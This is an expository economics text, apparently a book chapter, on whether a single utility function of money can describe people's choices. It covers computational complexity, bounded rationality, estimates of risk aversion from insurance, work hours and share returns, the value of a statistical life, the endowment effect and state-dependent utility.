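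How hard it is to work out a person's plan depends on how many variables the observer has to track. If wages vary independently from year to year, the total of savings and this year's pay is still the only variable needed, and a modern computer can find the plan quickly. If a good year at work makes another more likely, the current wage becomes a second variable, and if illness affects wages, health becomes a third.

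Concave utility can itself add a variable to the problem, the person's wealth. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, studied multi-step plans in which each step brings a gain or a cost and the person's utility depends on the total. Suppose a merchant's ship can be in any of 20 ports with any of 10 cargoes, giving 200 situations. If his utility is a straight line, the best next voyage in a given situation is the same whether he is rich or poor, because past profits add the same amount to every option. If his utility is concave, a voyage that suits a rich merchant may be too risky for a poor one. The observer then has to track his wealth as well, and with 100 levels of wealth there are 20,000 situations.

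Exponential curves partly escape this problem because past profits multiply the utility of every option by the same number, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. But Liu and Koenig point out that this advantage can disappear when the person discounts later gains. The best plan may then have to change over time, which makes it harder to find. So one number describes a person's situation only when nothing besides their money affects what they can do next.

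Goods that can't be divided cause a different problem. With n goods to take or leave, there are 2ⁿ possible bundles, which is about a thousand for 10 goods and over a billion for 30. The choice can still be easy. If all the goods cost the same and their values add up, the shopper can rank them by value and buy from the top until her money runs out. But Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, describe a shopper for whom no such method is known. She wants to make calls, send email, listen to music, store photos and so on, and each product does some of these things. She has to work out whether she can afford a set of products that together do them all.

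This problem is NP-complete. Roughly, a computer can quickly check any proposed bundle, but a method that always found the right bundle quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Gilboa and colleagues show that the problem is still this hard when the shopper's utility function has the well-behaved shape that economists usually assume. In their proof, the logarithm of utility is concave, so the search would be easy if she could buy fractions of a phone. The result concerns the worst case, and a shopper choosing among six products has only 64 bundles to consider.

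An observer using the money-maximiser model avoids all this by not asking which products the person buys. But if the curve is meant to show how good a life a given sum can buy, someone still has to work out which purchases would provide that life. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of John, who spends a little over 3 dollars each morning on coffee and a newspaper. He dislikes public transport but says he can't afford a car at 99 dollars a month. His friend Mary points out that he could if he gave up the coffee and the paper, and he buys the car. John learned no new fact about cars or his income, yet the same income now buys him a life he prefers. Until then, a curve showing the best life he could afford would have overstated how good his life was.

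### The observer's calculation and the person's

An observer can work out that an investor should have 51 per cent of her savings in a stock fund, but the investor may never have heard of variance. The observer may find the plan easy to compute, but this is no evidence that the investor has computed it. It is easy to mistake one for the other because both seem to involve the same calculation.

*A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* proves that purchases can't show whether a shopper's utility function is hard to maximise, even though real shoppers have limited time and brains. If a record of purchases fits any utility function at all, it also fits one that is easy to maximise. An observer therefore never needs a difficult function to describe what a shopper has already bought, but this doesn't show how she chose.

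Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that the way people choose affects what they choose. People have limited information and limited ability to calculate, so they often look through their options only until they find one that is good enough. Simon called this "satisficing", and called the wider idea bounded rationality. Suppose one dealer offers 6,500 and another offers 6,000 to the man selling his car to pay for a boat. The money-maximiser model predicts that he gets 6,500. But if he has decided that 5,900 would be fair and visits the lower-paying dealer first, he sells for 6,000 and never hears the better offer. To predict this, an observer has to know what he considers good enough and where he will look first, and can't work out either from the fact that he likes money.

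An economist can reply that looking around takes time, so perhaps the seller stopped because the expected gain from another visit wasn't worth the time. He can then still be a maximiser, but his calculation is harder because he needs to know how likely each possible offer is. If he has to save effort on that calculation too, he needs a plan for how long to think about it, and so on. At some point he must act without having worked out that the action is best.

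Satisficing can be hard too. *The complexity of choice and loss aversion* follows Simon in modelling a shopper who only wants an affordable bundle worth more than some threshold, and shows that with indivisible goods this problem is also NP-complete. But Simon's shopper can avoid this difficulty by lowering the threshold when she finds nothing that meets it.

Experiments support Simon's claim that people search little. *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods* (Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 20 people tried to fill a knapsack as profitably as possible from 10 items. Individually they looked at only 3.6 per cent of the feasible combinations, though together they covered 42.1 per cent. In the paper's own experiment, 180 people traded three indivisible goods for cash. Buyers who had been promised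 the same payments for the goods ended up with markedly different amounts of utility, which the researchers attribute to differences in mental effort. But three goods make only eight bundles, so the choice would have been simple at fixed prices. Prices moved as people traded, which may explain some of the differences instead.

### Practice and competition

The usual reply to Simon, which extends Friedman's argument about billiard players and firms, is that practice or competition will bring people close to the best plan without any calculation. This reply is most convincing for choices that people repeat often and whose results they can judge quickly. Someone who sells a used car every week soon learns to visit both dealers. Saving for old age is different, because people do it once and find out decades later whether they saved enough.

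Todd Allen and Christopher Carroll simulated a consumer who had an uncertain income, could not borrow, and had to learn how much to spend. A simple straight-line rule would have served her almost as well as the exact solution. But she tested each rule by living with it for a while, and Howitt and Özak report in *Adaptive Consumption Behavior* that she needed a million periods for a three-in-four chance of finding a good one.

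Howitt and Özak devised a much faster way to learn. Each period, their consumer looks back and asks whether the last of the money she spent would have been worth more to her now. If so, she spent too much, and she adjusts her rule a little. Within 500 periods, she has a more than 90 per cent chance of having found a rule that loses her less than half a per cent of her consumption. When consumers can also copy each other, some versions of the simulation take fewer than 100 periods. Average losses fall to around 1 per cent in fewer than 25 periods.

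If a period is a year, 25 periods fit within one person's life, but 500 are far too many. The difference between the two simulations suggests that the reply to Simon depends heavily on how people learn, which observers hoped they could ignore. Howitt and Özak's consumer also needs some sophistication, since in the main version she updates nine numbers each period and inverts a small matrix. They show that such a rule can work, but they don't show that people use it.

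Copying other people may help more than practice. We can easily see that a neighbour's arrangement would suit us even when we would never have thought of it, as John found when Mary mentioned the car. But people can also copy bad plans, and those who differ from their neighbours have fewer suitable ones to copy.

Even near-optimal behaviour may be hard to predict, because quite different choices can be almost equally good. For an investor with 400,000, a γ of 3 and the stock fund described above, the formula for the certain return gives these costs:

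| Fraction in the fund | Yearly cost of not holding 51 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5,140 |
| 25% | 1,360 |
| 40% | 250 |
| 60% | 140 |
| 75% | 1,080 |
| 100% | 4,580 |

With practice, she might well learn to avoid the two extremes. She is unlikely to learn to prefer 51 per cent to 40, because the difference is 250 a year and the fund's value typically moves by tens of thousands. An observer who predicts 51 per cent may therefore be wrong by 11 percentage points about someone who is making almost no mistake.

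Competition among investors is also a flawed substitute for calculation because it favours people with a particular attitude to risk, whether or not everyone else is planning well. Those whose wealth grows fastest come to own most of the market. With this fund, wealth grows fastest in the long run for someone who keeps 154 per cent of their wealth in it, which is the best plan for a person whose γ is 1. Their wealth grows about 1.7 percentage points a year faster than that of the investor who holds 51 per cent, but her plan is the right one for her because she dislikes risk more.

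## Measuring preferences from markets

An investor with a γ of 3 should hold 51 per cent of her savings in the stock fund, but so far her γ has been an assumption. To predict what a real investor will do, an observer has to estimate it. The observer also needs to know what people will give up money for. Otherwise, the model will keep predicting that a woman leaves her sick father for a job paying 20,000 more. Economists try to learn both from markets, by studying what people have bought, insured and earned.

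The model avoids learning each person's tastes, but it leaves open γ and, where a choice involves something besides money, the rate at which people trade that thing for money. Economists usually estimate both for a whole population, from records that insurers, employers and stock exchanges already keep. The result describes what people in general give up to live near their parents, which may be quite different from what this woman would give up.

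### Why choices between sums don't reveal curvature

The simplest transactions cannot be used to find γ, because every utility curve that rises with money, even a risk-seeking one, predicts that the car sellers take 6,500 over 6,000. Krishnamurthy (2025) explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that such choices reveal only how a person ranks the options, so any increasing transformation of a utility function fits them equally well. With a single good, every increasing function fits every record of choices. Afriat's theorem is therefore of interest only when there are at least two goods, and the money-maximiser has only one.

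Curvature describes how the utility of extra money changes with the amount a person already has, for example whether going from 100,000 to 110,000 matters more than going from 200,000 to 210,000. Choosing between two certain sums doesn't require comparing changes in utility, but deciding whether to bet on a coin toss does, because the person weighs a possible gain against a possible loss. People also make such comparisons when they save, weighing money this year against money in a later year, and when they work an extra hour, weighing the pay against the free time.

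Inferring γ from any of these choices requires a further assumption. For gambles, the observer has to know what the person thinks the odds are. For saving, economists usually assume that the value of one year's spending does not depend on spending in other years. Someone who earns 4 per cent on her savings and discounts the future by 1 per cent a year will then let her spending grow by about 3 per cent a year if γ is 1, and by 1 per cent if γ is 3. But γ then describes both her dislike of risk and her dislike of uneven spending over time. She might hate gambling and still be happy to live frugally now and well later. Mehra and Prescott (2003), in *The Equity Premium in Retrospect*, point out that there is no fundamental economic reason for the two dislikes to go together.

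### Car insurance

Insurance choices are useful for estimating γ because people buy insurance mainly out of dislike of risk. Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, used an Israeli car insurer's records on all 105,800 people who took out a first policy between 1994 and 1999. These customers chose a deductible, the part of each claim they would pay themselves. A typical customer could lower it by 182 dollars for an extra premium of 55 dollars. That is a fair price for someone who expects 0.30 claims a year. The average customer made only 0.245, but 18 per cent still paid for the lower deductible.

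Some of them may have been worse drivers. To separate dislike of risk from the likelihood of claiming, Cohen and Einav used customers' later claims to estimate how claim rates varied, and assumed that each customer knew their own rate. They then worked out how much dislike of risk would explain the choices. A customer with an average dislike of risk would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that wins 100 dollars or loses 56. If wealth is taken to be annual income, this corresponds to a γ of about 97, or 44 with a different form of utility function. Someone with the same income and a γ of 3 would accept the toss as long as the possible loss was less than about 98 dollars. The median γ, however, was below 1, so most customers were close to risk-neutral for risks of this size.

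The assumption that customers know their own claim rates matters a good deal. A driver who makes 0.245 claims a year but expects 0.31 will buy the lower deductible even if γ is zero. When Cohen and Einav allowed for customers being mistaken about their rates, the average dislike of risk fell but remained high. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) let people give probabilities the wrong weight, and found that customers substantially overweight small probabilities, which does much to explain their choice of deductible. If so, a γ calculated from deductibles alone partly measures how people weight probabilities.

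More detailed insurance menus can help to separate the risk people expect from their dislike of risk. For someone who expects many claims but is indifferent to risk, each further 100 dollars off the deductible is worth the same. Someone who dislikes risk values the first 100 most, because it comes off the largest loss. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows that if the plans on offer vary enough, researchers can separate the two from people's choices, without using claims data or assuming that people's beliefs are right.

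Cohen and Einav's estimates carry over to similar decisions, whatever they measure. Customers who chose the low deductible were also more likely to buy separate cover for windscreens, towing and car stereos. More than 97 per cent of customers who renewed kept the same deductible, although many probably gave the choice no thought.

### Hours of work

In *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, Chetty (2006) inferred γ from how much people choose to work, a decision that seems unrelated to risk. Suppose a worker lives entirely on her wages, and her wage rises by 1 per cent. Each hour now earns 1 per cent more, which is a reason to work longer. But she is also 1 per cent richer, so the value of a further dollar to her falls by γ per cent. The benefit of an extra hour therefore changes by 1 − γ per cent, so she works less if γ is above 1.

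How much less she works depends on how tiring the hours are. If the burden of an extra hour grows in proportion to the hours already worked, and her wage doubles, she would still work 40 hours a week with a γ of 1, but about 28 with a γ of 3. With the γ of 97 from the car insurance records, she would work about 20 hours for almost the same income as before.

People don't generally work much less when their wages rise. Chetty took 33 sets of estimates of how hours, employment and earnings respond to wages and to other income, and calculated the γ that each implied. The values ranged from 0.15 to 1.78, with a mean of 0.71. Economists disagree about how strongly people respond to wages, but almost none of them finds that higher wages greatly reduce work, and this is enough to keep γ low.

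The calculation also needs evidence from outside riskless choice. If people enjoy spending more when they are working, they might keep working the same hours even if γ is high. Chetty therefore looked at people whose hours had changed involuntarily. Studies of job loss find that spending falls by less than 10 per cent, and much of that fall is due to lack of insurance. Allowing for a somewhat larger effect over a lifetime raises the mean γ to 0.97. Chetty puts the upper limit at about 2.

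### Shares and government bills

Between 1889 and 1978, American shares returned an average of 6.98 per cent a year after inflation, and short-term, nearly riskless securities returned 0.80 per cent. The difference of 6.18 percentage points is the equity premium. If it is a reward for bearing risk, economists should be able to estimate from its size how much people dislike risk.

Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, tested this with a model economy of identical households whose spending grew by 1.8 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6 per cent, as American consumption had. They let γ be as high as 10, well above most estimates they knew of, and required the riskless return to lie between zero and 4 per cent. The largest premium they could produce was 0.35 percentage points, and its shortfall from the observed premium is known as the equity premium puzzle.

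Their 2003 article gives a short version of the argument. Shares tend to pay well when people are already spending freely and an extra dollar is worth less to them, so investors hold shares only if the average return makes up for it. In a simple case, the premium is approximately

γ × (variance of consumption growth)

The variance is only about 0.00125, so a γ of 10 yields a premium of about 1.4 points. To match the historical premium, γ has to be about 48. Households must also value satisfaction next year at only 55 per cent of the same satisfaction now, or the model's riskless return will be wrong. A high γ makes people reluctant to wait for a richer future, so they try to borrow, which drives up interest rates. With a γ of 10 and ordinary patience, the riskless return comes out at 12.7 per cent.

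The Merton–Samuelson rule gives a much smaller γ, about 1.5, for an investor who keeps all her savings in the stock fund. The rule assumes that her wealth moves with the fund, whereas Mehra and Prescott's calculation uses national consumption, which moves far less. The puzzle arises because shares look very risky in a portfolio but seem to add little to the risk in what people spend.

The premium may not be mainly a reward for risk. *Average debt and equity returns* compares shares with long-term savings instead of short-term bills, and allows for taxes, regulation and the cost of holding a varied portfolio. In peacetime, the gap then shrinks to less than 1 percentage point. Other economists have proposed rare disasters, limits on borrowing, or wages that people can't insure as explanations. Under any of these explanations, 48 is a bad estimate of γ because the calculation behind it leaves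 something out.

### One γ or several

If people had a single γ, it wouldn't matter which market an economist took it from. In fact it matters enormously. This is what the various estimates imply for the investor with the stock fund and for the household insuring its 300,000 house against fire:

| Source of the estimate | γ | Fraction of savings in the fund | Most the household would pay for fire cover |
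|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work, mean (Chetty) | 1 | 154% | 1,107 |
| Hours of work, upper limit (Chetty) | 2 | 77% | 2,386 |
| Share returns (Mehra and Prescott) | 48 | 3% | about 286,000 |
| Car insurance, mean (Cohen and Einav) | 97 | 2% | about 293,000 |

The last two figures for fire cover are absurd, since the household would pay nearly the value of the house to avoid a small chance of losing it. Matthew Rabin has shown that the model produces similarly absurd figures for anyone who is cautious about small bets.

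The extreme estimates aren't typical. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven spending over time. They found that the published estimates were too high on average, because some results are more likely than others to be published. After correcting for this, they put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Even within this much narrower range, the investor puts 22 per cent of her savings in the fund at 7 and borrows to invest more than she has at 1.

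Chetty concludes that people's caution in insurance and share markets comes only in small part from an extra dollar mattering less to them as they get richer. If that were the main reason, they would cut their hours sharply whenever their wages rose. Something else must be making them cautious, such as fear, misjudged odds or a special dislike of losses. An insurer can still use a high γ to predict sales of insurance, since it reflects the combined effect of all these causes. But that γ is the wrong number for working out how much more a dollar matters to a poor family than to a rich one, because the answer depends only on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls with wealth.

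Economists can respond by estimating γ separately for each kind of decision. Cohen and Einav see an advantage in estimating it from the same market where they mean to use it. This is sensible, but it saves the modeller less work, because each new kind of question needs new data. People also differ within a single market. If everyone had the mean γ of 97, the average car owner would have bought the low deductible, but 82 per cent of customers didn't. With the median γ, hardly any careful driver would have bought it.

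### Prices for things nobody sells

Markets also show what people will give up for things that have no price of their own. If two houses are identical except that one is under a flight path, and that one sells for 20,000 less, the marginal buyers value quiet at about 20,000. A woman who turns down an extra 20,000 a year to stay near her father shows that being near him is worth at least that much to her.

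The best-known use of the method is the value of a statistical life. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that need similar skills. Suppose workers accept 1,000 dollars a year for an added death risk of 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 such workers, we would expect one additional death a year, and together they receive 10 million dollars for bearing the risk. The implied value is

1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = 10 million dollars

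The figure is a rate of exchange for small risks. It doesn't mean that any of the workers would agree to die for 10 million dollars.

Governments use such figures to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation uses 13.7 million dollars, in 2024 prices, for each death prevented. By that figure, a crash barrier that costs 30 million dollars is worth building if it is expected to prevent three deaths (41.1 million dollars), but not if it is expected to prevent only two (27.4 million dollars).

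To infer a preference from wages, an economist has to assume that workers know the risk. Suppose a roofer accepts an extra 200 dollars for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, but he believes the added risk is 1 in 50,000. The economist calculates that he values his life at 2 million dollars, but the figure based on the risk he believed he was taking is 10 million.

His alternatives matter as well. If the only other work in town pays far less, he may take the roofing job even though it pays only slightly more than safe city jobs he can't get. The premium is then small because he had few jobs to choose from. Roofers may also mind danger less than other people do, so their wages would be a poor guide to what a nervous office worker would want to be paid for the same risk.

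*Making economics more human*, published by Oxford University Press, quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who credits revealed preference theory with covering all of humanity because it involves no speculation about what goes on in anyone's head. That is an advantage when predicting whether the roofer takes the job, but to say what he thinks his safety is worth, economists have to ask what he believed and what else he could have done.

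### Willingness to pay and wealth

Even when people know the risks and have good alternatives, how much they will pay depends on their wealth. Suppose two people would gain the same utility from a piano, but one has 40,000 and the other has 400,000. If the first would pay at most 400 for it, then with logarithmic utility the second would pay up to 4,000. With a γ of 2, the second would pay up to about 36,700. A seller who wants to predict who will buy the piano needs only these amounts. Comparing how much the two people want it requires adjusting for wealth, which depends on γ, and estimates of γ differ.

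The value of a statistical life rises with wealth for the same reason, and this provides another check on γ. Suppose a person gets utility u(w) if alive and none if dead. When the existing risk is small, they will accept a small added risk for a sum that implies a value of

u(w) / u′(w)

When wealth rises by 1 per cent, u′(w) falls by γ per cent and u(w) rises a little, so the ratio u(w)/u′(w) rises by more than γ per cent. With a γ of 48, someone 10 per cent richer would demand almost a hundred times as much. Chetty credits the general point to Louis Kaplow. In a 2003 review of such studies, W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy estimated that the value of a statistical life rises by only 0.5 to 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. Taken literally, this would put γ below 0.6, lower than most estimates from hours of work. The Department of Transportation applies the same value of a statistical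 life to everyone, so a barrier on a road through a poor district counts for as much as one in a rich district, though the residents might pay very different amounts.

### Buying and selling prices

The money-maximiser model predicts that the most a person would pay for a cheap object is almost exactly the least they would sell it for. Owning a mug makes someone richer by the value of a mug, which hardly moves them along the curve. (For something irreplaceable, the two can differ widely without any inconsistency. A patient can't pay more for a cure than she has or can borrow, but she might refuse any sum to go without it.)

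Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tested the prediction in 1990. They gave coffee mugs, which sold for 6 dollars in the university shop, to half of a group of 44 Cornell students, and let the owners trade with the others. Because they had handed out the mugs at random, about half of the 22 mugs should have been sold to students who valued them more. Only one to four were sold in each of four rounds of trading. The median owner wanted 5.25 dollars to sell, while the median buyer would pay between 2.25 and 2.75 dollars. The same students had traded tokens with a fixed cash value about as often as theory predicted, so they seemed to understand the market.

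In another version, a third group of students, the choosers, were not given a mug but could choose between a mug and money. Like the sellers, they would go home with either a mug or cash, so the two groups were equally wealthy. The median seller wanted $7.12, while the median chooser was content with $3.12, close to the $2.87 that buyers offered. Sellers apparently wanted more because they would be giving up something they already had. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler called this the endowment effect and explained it by loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size.

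Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap might come from the way the experiments were run. People are used to markets where it pays to ask for more than they would accept, and they may carry the habit into a laboratory where it can only cost them money. Plott and Zeiler explained the pricing procedure in detail, gave students paid practice with lotteries, and kept their answers anonymous. The gap for mugs disappeared, and if anything, buyers offered slightly more than sellers asked.

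Later experiments have only partly supported them. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the procedure in 2011 and also found no gap for mugs, but they did find one for the lotteries that students had practised on, which is hard to explain if the practice had cured a general misunderstanding. In 2015, Dietmar Fehr, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler tried to replicate the result and found a gap for mugs as well. Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt analysed 76 studies and calculated that selling prices averaged a little over three times buying prices. The ratio was smaller for ordinary goods and for people with more experience of the task.

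Experience outside the laboratory seems to help too. John List gave people at a sports-card market a small item and offered to swap it for another of similar value. Ordinary visitors mostly kept the first item, while professional dealers swapped about as often as the standard theory predicts. Economists can therefore trust a single price more when it comes from people who trade for a living.

Jonathan Chapman, Mark Dean and colleagues asked large samples of American adults for their buying and selling prices for lottery tickets, with real money at stake. People who would pay more for a ticket were hardly any more likely to demand a high price to sell one. For the general public, then, there may be no simple way to convert buying prices into selling prices, such as multiplying by three.

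The problem may be less serious for the value of a statistical life. Thomas Kniesner, W. Kip Viscusi and James Ziliak followed American workers as they changed jobs, and compared those who moved into more dangerous work, in effect selling safety, with those who moved into safer work, in effect buying it. They found no statistically significant difference between the values implied by the two groups' choices. This may be because workers have some practice at comparing jobs, whereas a village deciding what to ask for the forest beside it has probably never sold one.

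## What a single function of money assumes about a person's wants

Markets can show how much money people give up for quiet or safety, but not why they want the money. Standard economic theory assumes they want it for what it buys. Its utility function ranks bundles of food, housing, free time and other things, and doesn't include money. Martinez-Legaz and Quah, in *Risk Aversion over Incomes and Risk Aversion over Commodities*, therefore call aversion to income risk a derived concept, since people dislike an uncertain income only because it makes their consumption uncertain.

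### From goods to money

Suppose someone has a sum m to spend. Let x list the quantities she buys and p the prices, so that p·x is the total cost. Her indirect utility v(p, m) is the utility of the best bundle she can afford:

v(p, m) = the largest u(x) for which p·x ≤ m

Free time can be one of the goods, priced at the hourly wage she gives up. If prices never change, v depends only on m and can serve as the single function of money in the money-maximiser model.

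If u is concave and the goods are divisible, v is concave in m. To see why, take two sums, m₁ and m₂, and let x₁ and x₂ be the best bundles they can buy. Now give the person the average of the two sums. She can afford the average of the two bundles, because it costs no more than the average of the sums. Since u is concave, this average bundle is worth at least the average of u(x₁) and u(x₂), and the best bundle she can afford may be better still. In symbols,

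v(p, ½m₁ + ½m₂) ≥ u(½x₁ + ½x₂) ≥ ½u(x₁) + ½u(x₂) = ½v(p, m₁) + ½v(p, m₂)

The same steps work for unequal weights. So a person who dislikes gambles over bundles of goods also dislikes gambles over money.

The reverse also holds, under mild conditions, if she dislikes money gambles at all prices. Martinez-Legaz and Quah also work out how much aversion to risky bundles goes with a given aversion to risky incomes. For example, if her relative risk aversion, γ, is never below ½, she likes the best bundle that 100 can buy at least as much as a coin toss between any bundle costing 25 and any costing 225, even though the bundles in the toss cost 125 on average.

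The proof assumes that u is concave. Her purchases can't confirm this, because they show only how she ranks bundles. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* argues that the best uses of money run out first. This makes concavity plausible, but it adds an assumption about what there is to buy.

### Two people with the same curve

Suppose Ruth and Karl buy only petrol (x) and restaurant meals (y). Ruth's utility is x^0.2·y^0.8 and Karl's is x^0.8·y^0.2. Each of them does best when the last unit of money spent on petrol adds as much utility as the last unit spent on meals. For utilities of this form, that happens when the share of the budget spent on each good equals its exponent. Ruth therefore spends a fifth of her money on petrol and Karl spends four-fifths, whatever the prices and however much money they have.

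If both prices are 1, each of them has

v = 0.2^0.2 × 0.8^0.8 × m ≈ 0.606m

This is a straight line, so neither of them minds risk. We can make both risk-averse by replacing v with v^(1−γ)/(1−γ), using the same γ for each. Each still ranks bundles as before, so their shopping doesn't change. *Mathematical methods for economic theory* proves that a rising concave function of a concave function is concave, so this change can't undo any concavity the function already has.

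Ruth and Karl now make the same choice from any set of money gambles, while filling their baskets in opposite proportions. (They aren't necessarily equally well off, since the scale of each utility is arbitrary.) An insurer who knows only γ can predict what cover they buy. But if the price of petrol doubles, v is multiplied by 2^−0.2 for Ruth and by 2^−0.8 for Karl:

| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
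| Petrol and meals bought with 100 | 20 and 80 | 80 and 20 |
| v when both prices are 1 | 0.606m | 0.606m |
| Loss of v when petrol doubles in price | 13% | 43% |
| Money needed to be as well off as with 100 before | 115 | 174 |
| Value of a further unit of money, relative to before, if γ is 3 | 1.32 | 3.03 |

A function of money alone does not show whom a price rise would hurt more, so it can be adequate only while prices stay fixed. It also requires that everything else people want is either for sale or separable from money, that more money is always better, that tastes are stable, and that money is worth the same in every state of life.

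### When prices move

The price of petrol can affect even choices that seem to be purely about money. Suppose petrol is as likely to double in price as to stay the same. Ruth and Karl each have 100 and a γ of 3. Someone offers each of them a contract that pays 10 if the price doubles and costs 10 if it doesn't. Under a function of money alone, this is an ordinary fair bet, which a risk-averse person refuses. But a further unit of money is worth about three times as much to Karl if the price doubles, so he signs. To Ruth it is worth only a third more, which doesn't quite make up for the risk, so she refuses.

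The result depends on γ. If γ is 1, the price of petrol does not affect the value of an extra unit of money, so Karl refuses the contract, although the price rise hurts him as much as before. If γ is below 1, he would rather have extra money when petrol is cheap, because it buys more then.

An economist could keep the model by measuring each person's money by how much of their usual basket it buys. But Ruth and Karl would then need different price indices, and constructing them would require knowing their tastes, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary. One index for everybody is enough if relative prices never change. Crossley and Low (2011), in *Is the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Constant?*, don't find that assumption credible, and they too use petrol as a counterexample. They also reject the assumption that each person divides their budget in the same proportions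 at every level of spending, as Ruth and Karl do, because it would rule out luxuries and necessities.

The derivation of v also assumes that people decide what to buy after they learn how much money they have. Someone who earns 3,000 a month and has signed a lease for 1,500 has already committed half her pay. If her pay falls by 300, she has to cut the full 300 from the other 1,500, so a 10 per cent cut in pay becomes a 20 per cent cut in everything except rent. She will be more cautious about moderate losses than v suggests, at least until the lease runs out.

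### How shopping restricts the curve

Ruth's and Karl's tastes put no limit on γ, because each of them divides a budget in fixed proportions, whatever its size. Real households spend a smaller share on food as they get richer, which links their shopping to their attitude to risk.

The connection comes from Roy's identity, which recovers purchases from v:

quantity of good j = −(∂v/∂pⱼ) / (∂v/∂m)

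A driver who buys 80 litres needs about 0.80 to make up for a price rise of 0.01 a litre, so dividing the compensation by the price rise gives approximately the amount she buys. If someone is indifferent to risk at all prices and incomes, her indirect utility v(p, m) at prices p and income m must have the form a(p) + b(p)m. By Roy's identity, the amount she buys of each good is then a linear function of m. Stiglitz (1969), in *Behavior Towards Risk with Many Commodities*, showed that risk neutrality restricts demand in this way and examined the implications of several other attitudes to risk.

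Crossley and Low apply similar reasoning to the usual assumption that γ is constant. If it doesn't vary with spending or with relative prices, the share of the budget that goes on any good must be

A + B·m^(γ−1)

with log m replacing the power when γ is 1. A and B depend on prices and differ between goods, but γ has to be the same for all of them. Suppose households that spend 20,000 a year put 40 per cent of it into food, and households that spend 40,000 put in 30 per cent. At 80,000, the formula gives a food share of 23 per cent if γ is ½, 20 per cent if γ is 1 and 10 per cent if γ is 2. If γ is 3, the share is minus 10 per cent, so a γ of 3 can't be right for all these households.

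If γ is constant, a household's grocery bills reveal its attitude to risk, although riskless choices normally reveal nothing about it. Crossley and Low take this strange result as a sign of how strong the assumption is. The link between budgets and risk also makes the assumption easy to test, because economists have far more data on household budgets than on how people respond to interest rates. The formula describes each good's share with two terms, a constant and a power of m. Studies of household budgets typically find that describing the shares takes at least three terms and possibly four, so Crossley and Low conclude that γ can't be constant.

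Their test assumes that the households have the same γ, though comparing similar households can make this assumption more plausible. A large survey can also detect departures from the formula that are too small to matter to an insurer. The result is a more serious problem for calculations that require γ to be exactly constant, such as the Merton–Samuelson rule that rich and poor should hold the same fraction of their savings in a stock fund.

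### Wants that are not for sale

The woman who stays near her sick father values something she can't buy. Let m be her money and z her closeness to him, and suppose her utility is v(m) + g(z). When she chooses between two pension funds, g(z) is the same for both, so we can predict her choice from money alone. When she chooses between jobs in different cities, g(z) differs, so money alone isn't enough. Separability therefore lets an observer ignore one of her wants only when the choice doesn't affect it.

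Often z also changes what money can do. A junior doctor who works 80 hours a week has little use for a bigger holiday budget. A friend with the same income and free weekends would get more from the same bonus. In theory the doctor could buy free time at the price of her hourly wage, but her hospital offers 80 hours or nothing. Her curve will change on the day she leaves, even if her new job pays exactly the same. (Some people also refuse to put a price on certain things at all, which is a different problem.)

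### Unwanted money and changing tastes

The assumption that more money is always better usually seems safe, because someone who doesn't want extra money can give it away. But a man who is trying to stop gambling may ask his sister to look after his wages. He would rather have 200 in his account on Saturday than 2,000, because he is afraid he would bet the other 1,800 instead of giving it away. A model in which he always picks the best available use of his money cannot represent this fear.

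Tastes can also change with what people are used to. Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, analyse models of habit formation, in which past consumption affects current choices. Suppose, for example, that the utility of this year's spending is the logarithm of the amount by which it exceeds half of last year's. Two people each spend 60,000 this year. One spent 30,000 last year, so her spending is 45,000 above that level. The other spent 90,000, so his is only 15,000 above it. An extra unit of money is worth three times as much to him. His γ is 4 and hers is 1⅓, although they have the same utility function and spend the same amount this year.

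Stigler and Becker could say that the underlying taste has stayed the same and only the stock of habit has changed, as they argued about people who learn to love music. This keeps the assumption of stable tastes, but an observer would have to track the habit as well as the money.

### Money in sickness and in health

Economists call a person's utility state-dependent when the value of money depends on their circumstances, as it did for Bernoulli's prisoner. Health is the case they have studied most carefully.

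Illness could make money more or less valuable to a person. Someone in poor health may get less out of travel and restaurants. But Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo point out in *Approaches to Estimating the Health State Dependence of the Utility Function* that prepared meals and help with self-care can partly substitute for good health, which would make money more valuable to someone who is ill.

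In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013) tested which effect is larger. They used surveys that followed older Americans over several years, and took reported happiness as a proxy for utility. If money matters less in illness, the difference in happiness between richer and poorer people should shrink as they get sicker, and it did. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases was associated with a fall of 10 to 25 per cent in the value of further consumption, compared with its value to someone with no chronic disease.

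Suppose a woman planning her retirement has insurance that pays all her medical bills, and she plans to spend 40,000 in a healthy year. She should divide her money so that the last unit she spends is worth the same to her in sickness as in health. In a year of illness on this scale, she should then plan to spend about 36,300 to 38,600 if γ is 3, or about 30,000 to 36,000 if γ is 1. If her preferences were a function of money alone, she would plan to spend 40,000 whether she was ill or healthy. Finkelstein and colleagues' own calibrations suggest that an effect of this size can substantially change how much people should save and how generous health insurance should be.

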